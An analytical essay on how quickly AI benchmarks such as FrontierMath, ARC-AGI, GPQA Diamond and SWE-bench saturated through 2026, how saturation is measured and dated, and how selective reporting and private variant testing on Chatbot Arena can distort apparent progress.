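A benchmark can rank systems, and show roughly how fast they are improving at its task, only over the range of ability where its scores rise steeply. Between 2012 and 2015, the best error rate on ImageNet fell by more than three quarters. On MNIST, another test of image recognition, the best system already made fewer than 25 errors, so MNIST scores could show little of the field's progress in those years.

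Comparing scores between tasks can also mislead. *Learning string edit distance* notes that in 1996 the same speech technology had an error rate above 45% on Switchboard and below 5% on speech read aloud, so speech recognition could look barely started or nearly finished depending on the test. Contextual AI's chart tries to make benchmark histories comparable by setting each benchmark's starting score to −1 and the human score to 0. But SQuAD started 42 points below the human score and GLUE about 17, so a one-point gain on GLUE moves the curve about two and a half times as far as a one-point gain on SQuAD.

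Forecasting from the early part of a curve is harder still. Scores on the test of equally hard questions described above could be 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7% in its first three years. On a test where scores can't exceed 50% because half the questions have faulty answers, they could be 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.5%. If each test had 200 questions, the difference in the third year would be less than half a question. The lower ceiling would become apparent only three years later, when the scores would be 50% and 33%.

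The date of the steep part is also uncertain, because early scores are based on few correct answers. A model with a true score of 0.7% has about a one-in-four chance of getting nothing right on 200 questions. Guessing adds to the uncertainty. With four options per question, a model that knows 5% of the answers scores about 29%, roughly one standard error above a model that knows none. At the growth rate in the example, the score would reach 45% two years later.

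Even long after a benchmark's fastest gains, the date of a milestone can depend on how the milestone is defined. In May 2015 Saon, Kuo and colleagues extrapolated from the history of Switchboard and expected systems to reach human accuracy "within the next decade". Microsoft announced human parity 17 months later, using its own measurement of the human error rate, 5.9%. The announcement was premature by IBM's measurement of 5.1%. In 2021 the record under the official scoring was still above the 4% that the forecast had cited.

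## How quickly deliberately hard benchmarks were solved, 2023 to 2026

After models quickly saturated tests such as SQuAD and GLUE, several groups tried from 2023 to build longer-lasting tests on which even the best models would start near zero. Such tests have become harder to make. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on a podcast that making a benchmark that started at zero used to be almost too easy. By late 2026, models had passed 90% on most of these tests, and the newer ones had generally lasted the shortest time.

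### What made each test hard

GPQA Diamond tests expert knowledge that is hard to find with a web search. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) does the same on a larger scale, with 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects, excluding those that the models of the time could answer. No model reached 10% in the first results.

FrontierMath also keeps nearly all of its problems secret. Mathematicians wrote 338 problems for the benchmark, and Epoch AI has published only 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python function that returns an exact value, often a whole number, so a computer can grade it and a plausible but incomplete argument gets no credit.

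SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can find and fix faults in large codebases. GPT-4o solved 33% of the tasks when OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024.

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and the private ones are new to the model. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

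ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score at launch was 0.51%.

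### FrontierMath, from 2% to 94%

The best models solved about 2% of FrontierMath's problems at its release in November 2024. By September 2026 they had reached 94%, as Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath in July 2025. It contained 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The best model on the day of the announcement, o4-mini, solved three of them, or 6.25%, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In the autumn, GPT-5 Pro solved six in tests described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. With so few problems, the rise from three to six could be luck. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a run by Epoch AI, dated 29 September 2026, in which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%,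 a rise too large to be luck.

One GPT-5 Pro run used the ChatGPT web app, with web search and code execution, and another used Epoch AI's usual setup. Each solved six problems, or 13%, so the choice of tools made no visible difference to the score. Only four of the problems were solved in both runs, and counting a problem as solved if either run got it raises the score to 17%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. However, GPT-5 Pro solved, at least once, five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (11%). One would expect the reverse if the access had helped.

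Epoch AI also changed the test in June 2026, correcting 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, counting the two public ones, and removing seven. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the old version. Part of the rise to 100% may therefore come from these changes, although correcting an official answer helps only a model that can solve the problem.

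The effect of extra computation is harder to isolate. The current rules allow up to a million tokens (word fragments) per problem, counting what the model reads and writes. This large allowance suits models trained to reason at length, so the scores reflect both better models and longer reasoning.

### The effect of computation and tools on ARC-AGI

Nearly five years after the release of ARC-AGI-1, the record was still 39%. It passed 40% in July 2024, according to announcements by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. The same version solved 72% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, so its gains extended beyond puzzles.

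ARC Prize (2025) links 2024's progress to reasoning models and 2025's to refinement loops, in which software repeatedly has a model check and improve its answer. Better software and better models often arrived together. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq adapted its prompts and code to the new GPT-5.2 and scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, about 15 points above the previous best, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

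A separate ARC Prize contest limits computation by requiring entries to run without internet access, on fixed hardware and within a time limit. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 still rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder compressed an open model to fit this hardware. Several agents then wrote and tested programs for the puzzles, and another revised their answers. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many such choices, including further training of the model.

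ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest evidence of how tools affect scores, because researchers ran the same models with different software around them. With the official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to retained reasoning, which carries over from one move to the next, and compaction, which condenses a long conversation. Zeng and colleagues reached 95% with the same model and a system called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They did not retrain the model, but they reran every game that scored below 80, with more reasoning, and kept the higher score.

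ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also uses the developer's own features for retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations. The GPT-6 Astra figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Faisal and ARC Prize's results list.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
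|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These models score within three points of one another with the adapter and up to 31 points apart without it. Removing the adapter also moves Claude Fable 5.2 from third place to first. The same games can therefore be saturated under one set of conditions and still informative under another.

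Longer reasoning also matters more without the adapter. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum, although it was 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The standard test cost less at the maximum setting than at the medium one, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, perhaps because a model that plans better makes fewer useless moves.

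Better models made a large difference too. On ARC Prize's semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September with the standard setup. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even once models could finish the games.

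### How long each defence lasted

In this table, "by" marks the latest month in which a crossing could have happened, and a dash means the listed sources do not establish a figure.

| Benchmark and design | Release | Best score at release | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Best score found | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: expert-written science questions | Nov 2023 | 39% | by May 2024 | by Feb 2026 | 96.3% | Rein and colleagues (release); Vals AI (crossings); Artificial Analysis (best) |
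| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | Aug 2024 | 33% | by Dec 2024 | – | 80.9% (Feb 2026) | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert-written questions in many subjects | Jan 2025 | under 10% | – | – | – | Phan and colleagues |
| FrontierMath: unpublished maths problems | Nov 2024 | about 2% | by Sept 2026 | by Sept 2026 | 94% | Epoch AI (release); Todd (the rest) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: harder unpublished problems | July 2025 | 6.25% | by Sept 2026 | by Sept 2026 | 100% | Epoch AI (date); Manifold (release score); LLM Reference (the rest) |
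| ARC-AGI-1: novel grid puzzles | 2019 | – (39% in June 2024) | by Dec 2024 | by June 2026 | 98.5% | ARC Prize (2024 score); OpenAI (50%); ARC Prize (the rest) |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | Mar 2025 | – | by Dec 2025, public puzzles | by July 2026 | 95.8% | The Decoder (50%); ARC Prize (the rest) |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, standard setup | Mar 2026 | 0.51% | by Sept 2026 | not by 4 Dec 2026 | 81.2% | Zeng and colleagues (release); ARC Prize (50%); Faisal (the rest) |
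| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Mar 2026 | – | by Sept 2026 | by Sept 2026 | 100% | ARC Prize (crossings); ARC Prize (best) |

ARC-AGI-1, the first set of novel puzzles, took the longest to solve, with scores staying below 50% for about five years. Models passed 90% on its harder successor within 16 months, so the puzzle format was not much of a barrier once models could reason at length.

Keeping FrontierMath's problems private did not delay high scores by much, either. FrontierMath went from release to over 90% in at most 22 months, while GPQA Diamond, whose questions are public, took between 21 and 27 months. Privacy guards against memorised answers, but models can still learn to solve problems of the same kind. Burnham considers GPQA a success because reasoning models immediately saturated some maths benchmarks but left room for improvement on GPQA. He credits the expensive process of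 having many experts check each question.

Making tasks longer has also been less of an obstacle than designers expected. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model must recreate a whole program from its documentation. The model can run the original but cannot see its code. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, meant the benchmark to be very hard. Before its release, models could already recreate a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. In those early runs, they could not yet recreate programs of around 100,000 lines. The exact specification helps, because a model can keep comparing its version with the original to see what is left to fix.

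### Slay the Spire

SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath let a model work mostly in text and code. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's SpireClimb, in which a model has to play a strategy game by clicking on the screen, for long stretches and without help. In the game, Slay the Spire, a player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a series of battles.

In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models were winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. Six months earlier, models had struggled to win at all. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85% at that setting.

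Models are far behind the best human players at the hardest setting, even though their win rates at base difficulty suggest that they have mastered the game. Astra's shortfall at the hardest setting probably comes from weak strategy, because a model that clicks on the wrong things or loses track of the game would often lose at base difficulty too.

The game came out nearly a decade ago, so models' training data may include a lot of advice about it. To check how much this helped, Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, but that setting is easier, and top players win about 95% of runs there. Those players' odds of winning are about 28 times Astra's in the original and 35 times in the sequel. Given how rough the human estimates are, the two gaps are about the same, which suggests that familiarity with the original explains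 little of Astra's score on it.

A specialised program has done much better at the hardest setting. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes a game engine that won 90 of 100 runs with one of the game's characters. The engine gets far more practice and search than a general model does. It learned by playing about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer, and it searches up to 262,000 positions before each move.

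### Hard tests that still separated the best models in late 2026

The hardest setting of Slay the Spire was still far from saturated in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 came out in November, so the best win rate may have risen since. ARC-AGI-3 also remained useful in its standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% in the results of 4 December. Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The trial of models on Epoch AI staff's own work was also unsaturated in October, when no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards.

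The 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence of room for improvement because it dates from February 2026 and is already close to the benchmark's ceiling of roughly 84%. The first results on Humanity's Last Exam are even older, so they are of little use for judging current models.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas, whereas known ideas were enough to pass the earlier tests.

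## Surveys of many benchmarks: how long they last before saturating

Benchmarks with long score histories are mostly famous ones, so their lifetimes may not be typical. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in language processing and computer vision. It uses results up to mid-2021 from Papers With Code, then the largest central collection of benchmark results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so we can't tell how fast scores rose on the rest. Some results may be missing from the collection. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of papers that it held about a third of all record scores.

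A program then grouped 1,079 score curves from 654 benchmarks by shape. Each curve had at least five entries spread over at least a year. Scores grew continuously in 43% of the curves, rose early and then flattened in 35%, and stayed flat for a long time before jumping in 22%.

The 35% can include benchmarks that were not saturated. A curve can also flatten when methods stall or researchers lose interest, as Ott and colleagues point out. Nobody had worked out floors and ceilings for thousands of benchmarks, so Ott and colleagues measured each gain as a share of the total rise from a benchmark's first result to its last. On that scale, a benchmark that researchers abandoned at 60% can look the same as one that levelled off at 99%.

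### The chart of time to human level

The best-known picture of shrinking benchmark lifetimes comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*. Their chart puts every benchmark on a scale from −1 at its release to 0 at human level, with the formula

rescaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

where X is a model's score, H is the human score and S is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On GLUE, which started at about 70 with a human score of 87, a model scoring 80 would be at −0.41. Kiela and colleagues concluded that models used to need decades to pass human performance and now routinely did so within a few years.

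In 2023, Kiela and three co-authors extended the chart on Contextual AI's blog, adding language-model tests such as HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely continuation of a scene. The new curves were slightly less steep than those of GLUE and SuperGLUE, contrary to the chart's main trend. They link this to a shift toward testing models after showing them only a few examples of a task, or none.

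Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* lists the 12 benchmarks in the extended chart. Only MNIST and Switchboard are from the 1990s, so the claim about decades depends on them, and the human scores for both are doubtful.

### An index of saturation for 60 language-model benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues did not use human scores. They reviewed 61 technical reports and similar documents that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and selected text-based benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them and had usable leaderboards. They added others to fill gaps, for example in multilingual testing, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, languages, answer format and known faults.

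Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores. With s₁ and s₅ as the two scores and n as the number of questions, the calculation is

- SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models have similar scores and near 0 when their scores are far apart. On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points, an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

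That share depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, the number of questions, while this one divides by the square root of n so that test size does not dominate the result. This makes the estimated noise 4.7 times as large for a 500-question test. The last column below shows the index recalculated for the five benchmarks that the paper works through.

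| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Published index | Index with usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, corresponds to an index of about 0.02. With the usual standard error, the first- and fifth-ranked models are still too close to separate on LiveBench and MATH-500, but not on LiveCodeBench. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also uses this setting, with the same cut-offs, on seven writing benchmarks.

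The index also leaves out half of the paper's definition of saturation, the requirement that scores be near the ceiling. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation. Stagnation can end, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, an example that Akhtar and colleagues give in a later presentation. The index would also rise if rival developers caught up with each other, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between top models is shrinking. The 48% is therefore better read as the share of benchmarks on which the top five models had similar scores.

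### Which benchmarks saturated

The paper tests five hypotheses about what makes benchmarks saturate faster.

| Hypothesis | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | True of the raw rates, but the multilingual ones were 16 months younger on average |
| Human-written benchmarks resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Unclear: expert-written ones did better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, while synthetic ones had low saturation but were recent |
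| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Slightly higher saturation with age; no significant link with citations once age is taken into account |

An appendix adds a sixth hypothesis, that benchmarks whose questions follow a template saturate faster. The difference was not significant.

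The age effect is small. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age was still one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the properties. The sample selection may hide part of the effect, because an old benchmark that developers had dropped as too easy by 2022 was unlikely to appear in five of their later reports.

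Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. Some of this is arithmetic, since the index is calculated partly from the number of questions. If MATH-500 had 2,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.84. The practical advice still holds, because more questions make small differences easier to detect.

The result on hidden test data, which has attracted the most attention, is based on only four private benchmarks in the published version of the study. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%, so the study could easily have missed a large protective effect. The presentation nonetheless lists private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation. FrontierMath, which saturated quickly even though its problems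 are secret, is one more case against a protective effect.

### Three ways to date saturation

Time to saturation is the time from a benchmark's release until it counts as saturated. Writers use at least three criteria for saturation: a model matches the human score, a model scores above 90%, or the benchmark no longer separates the best models.

GPQA Diamond shows how far apart these dates can be. OpenAI's o1 passed the human experts about 10 months after the benchmark's release, and the first score above 90% came between 21 and 27 months after it. The loss of discrimination may have come before the 90% mark. Akhtar and colleagues list a set of top scores running from 87.7% for Grok 4 to 82.9% for GLM 4.6. With 198 questions, that gap is only 1.4 standard errors. (The paper gives the number of questions as 564, but its index is above 0.7 with either figure.)

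The human criterion depends on which people take the test. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. A fixed 90% threshold doesn't account for a benchmark's highest achievable score, which is roughly 84% for SWE-bench Verified. By that criterion, the benchmark might never saturate, although OpenAI stopped using it after 18 months. Models passed the human score before they reached 90% on GPQA Diamond and, as Stanford HAI noted in 2023, on some other benchmarks, including one with questions about images.

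Loss of discrimination between models is closest to what users of a benchmark care about, but it depends on the scoring rule. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks for AI agents. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, contest scores separate the top ten agents, but the same agents tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. In a new run of Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the pass/fail tests discard. A saturated benchmark can therefore distinguish models again if the same tasks are scored differently.

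### Whether benchmark lifetimes are shrinking

According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), MNIST and ImageNet drove progress for years, whereas newer benchmarks do so only for months. The host of an Epoch AI podcast said that most benchmarks last for months and very good ones for a year or two, shorter than the one to three years Epoch AI has estimated elsewhere.

Ghosh gives approximate times from release to human level for eight benchmarks, shown here in order of release.

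| MNIST | ImageNet | SQuAD | GLUE | SuperGLUE | MMLU | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the decline comes from MNIST, whose human score was not measured. The six language benchmarks, released from 2016 on, show no steady trend, and the one that lasted longest, MMLU, came out after GLUE and SuperGLUE. The ImageNet figure would be nearly five years if the count started with the first contest in 2010.

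Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated. This is better evidence that short lifetimes are common, but not that they have become more common, because a snapshot does not show how many of the older benchmarks had saturated by the same age.

Lifetimes are also a poor measure of the speed of progress unless the benchmarks start equally far from saturation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and considers one that starts at 80% already dead. If a test that starts at 2% lasts as long as GLUE, which started fairly close to the human score, models probably improved much more during that test's lifetime than during GLUE's. Equal lifetimes would then suggest faster progress, which would fit the faster growth of Epoch AI's capability index since the first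 reasoning models.

### Correcting for benchmarks that have not saturated yet

Lists of saturation times usually include only benchmarks that have saturated, which makes the typical lifetime of recent benchmarks look shorter than it is.

| Benchmark | Released | Saturated | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2021 | January 2025 | 48 months |
| B | January 2022 | January 2024 | 24 months |
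| C | January 2024 | not yet | 36 months so far |
| D | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| E | July 2025 | not yet | 18 months so far |

Averaging only the completed lifetimes would be misleading, because it leaves out recent benchmarks that have not yet saturated. The average would fall by two thirds, from 36 months for the two older benchmarks to 12 for the recent ones, but the recent figure comes from D alone. C is left out even though it has already lasted three times as long as D. Counting C and E as saturated on the day of the study would also be wrong, since their final lifetimes will be longer.

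Statisticians call such durations right-censored, meaning that only a lower limit is known, and handle them with survival analysis. Researchers use these methods for patients in clinical studies, spells of unemployment and the failure of machine parts, where heavy censoring is normal. The median share of censored cases was 57% in the 54 datasets used in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026).

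The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates what share of benchmarks is still unsaturated at each age. Whenever a benchmark saturates, the analyst multiplies the running estimate by the share of those still under observation that survived:

- At 12 months, D saturates and the other four survive, so the estimate is 4/5, or 80%.
- At 18 months, the record of E ends. The estimate does not change, but E no longer counts among the benchmarks under observation.
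- At 24 months, B saturates while A and C survive, so the estimate is 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
- At 36 months, the record of C ends.
- At 48 months, A saturates. It was the only one left, so the estimate falls to zero.

The estimated share still unsaturated first drops below half at 48 months, so that is the median lifetime. The median of the three completed lifetimes is only 24 months. If the analyst estimates the two groups separately, the share still unsaturated after two years is 50% for the older benchmarks and 67% for the recent ones, so the apparent fall in lifetimes disappears. Five benchmarks are far too few to show that lifetimes have risen.

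None of the three surveys estimates lifetimes this way, and doing so with real benchmarks would raise further problems. The method assumes that a benchmark whose record ends early had the same prospects as those that stay under observation, which is false if developers stop publishing scores because a test has become too easy. It is also hard to tell when a record has ended. Ott and colleagues counted more abandoned benchmarks in 2021 than in any other year, but warned that this was probably in part because their data ended, since a benchmark without recent results may still receive new ones. Finally, the method requires the date when each benchmark saturated, which a single snapshot of a leaderboard does not contain. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that future studies follow leaderboards continuously.

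## Result databases, and which benchmarks get built and reported

Most charts of AI progress use scores that someone else collected. Test authors and developers make choices first, and then the collectors decide which tests and models to include. All of these choices can change how fast progress appears to be.

Papers With Code, the collection that Ott and colleagues used, linked research papers to their code and to tables of the best results on each task. Its owner, Meta, closed it on 24–25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA, a site intended to replace it. The data are still public, as Coursera notes, but nobody maintains the tables. Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, has been rebuilding the site with AI agents that extract results from papers. He checks the results himself.

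Stanford's annual AI Index report also mostly compiles published results. Stanford's HELM project instead ran 30 models under the same conditions in 2022. Until then, the average model had results on only 18% of HELM's core tests, and HELM raised this to 96%.

Epoch AI (2024) opened its benchmarking hub in November 2024, combining its own runs with outside results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index for which the company runs every test itself. LMArena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions. On its main leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

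| Database | Who runs the tests | Settings | Coverage | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers With Code | Authors of papers | Vary by paper | 3,765 benchmarks by mid-2021 | Not re-run |
| AI Index | Mostly the original sources | Vary by source | Changes with each edition | Not re-run |
| HELM | Stanford | Same for all models | 30 models at launch | Included at launch |
| Epoch AI | Epoch AI, outside leaderboards and developers | Fixed for its own runs | 59 benchmarks and 264 models in its index | Some re-run |
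| Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | Same prompts for all models | 9 tests; 461 ranked entries in April 2026 | Some have no score on the latest version |
| LMArena | Visitors | Visitors' own prompts | Over 400 models by April 2025 | Few or no new votes once retired |

The 461 entries come from a newsletter by Doroshenko and the 400 models from LMArena (2025). Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks. It runs 13 itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. It has run GPQA Diamond on a version of GPT-4 that is older than the benchmark. For models it has tested only on the faulty first version of FrontierMath, it keeps the old scores and adjusts them for the error rate.

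### Tests that current models fail

Some test authors look for tasks that current models fail and also discard individual questions that models answer correctly, as Humanity's Last Exam did. Scores on such tests rise faster than they would on a typical set of tasks in the same field, because the tests leave out what models could already do.

Discarding the questions a model answers correctly can make scores rise later without any progress. Suppose a model always fails 500 of the 1,000 questions in a draft benchmark and has an even chance on each of the others. It answers about 250 correctly, and the developers discard those. Its score on the remaining 750 is zero, but on a second attempt it would get about 125 right, or 17%. An equally good successor would therefore appear to gain 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam this effect was less than 10 points, since no model reached 10% in the first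 results.

Abandoned tests bias the record in the other direction. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham advised benchmark builders to try out a few tasks early and to consider another project if models solve them. If the abandoned projects go unpublished, the record omits some of the fastest gains. Burnham thinks a test is useful even if models pass it on the day of its release, because it shows what they can do.

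### Scores that developers choose to publish

A developer can run many benchmarks on a new model and publish only the flattering results. This makes progress look faster only if developers become more selective over time. If every published score were five points too high, the trend would have the same slope.

Selective reporting may even hide some progress in Epoch AI's data. The scores that Epoch AI takes from developers are mostly for older tests, such as HellaSwag and SuperGLUE. If those scores are too high, early models look better than they were, and later gains look smaller.

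The effect of favourable settings is easier to measure than the effect of unpublished results. Despite the 10-point discrepancy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond in 2024, a later review by Epoch AI found that developers' scores on this test matched independent runs. Larger differences remain on coding tests. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter calls OpenAI's approach gaming, but says its changes to the test might be justified. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold, the software that operates the model, moved scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, so a large gap can arise without dishonesty.

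### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined selective reporting on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Many of them worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 random comparisons from January to March 2025 and used the models' statements about their identity to trace unreleased models to their developers.

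Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over three months. Developers could see the scores of all their variants and publish only the best one.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of σ points, the best of 10 scores will on average be 1.54σ too high, and the best of 27 about 2σ. To see the effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, which implies a σ of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 20 points too high, enough to raise an expected win rate from 50% to 53%. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059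 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The paper also simulates the gain, but reports about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a σ of 65. Voting noise alone would produce a much smaller σ, so the variants would have to differ greatly in quality.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It added that any provider may test variants, under rules that have been public since March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

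LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This does not answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose between two chance results will publish the higher one. The argument about fresh votes is stronger, because fresh votes remove the luck from a score. However, they do not remove the advantage of choosing a variant that suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best variant for other uses. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that its experimental Llama 4 model was customised to appeal to human voters.

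Singh and colleagues tested how specific such gains can be by training three copies of a model on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on Arena itself.

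Private testing makes progress look faster if developers test more variants each year. Singh and colleagues tracked private variants for only three months, so their data do not show whether the number rose from year to year.

The study also found a problem with comparing old and new models, whose ratings may rest on different mixes of prompts. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in LMArena's comparisons, though it listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in less than two years.

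According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began to label the scores of models first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In its April 2026 policy, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models, but it still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately.

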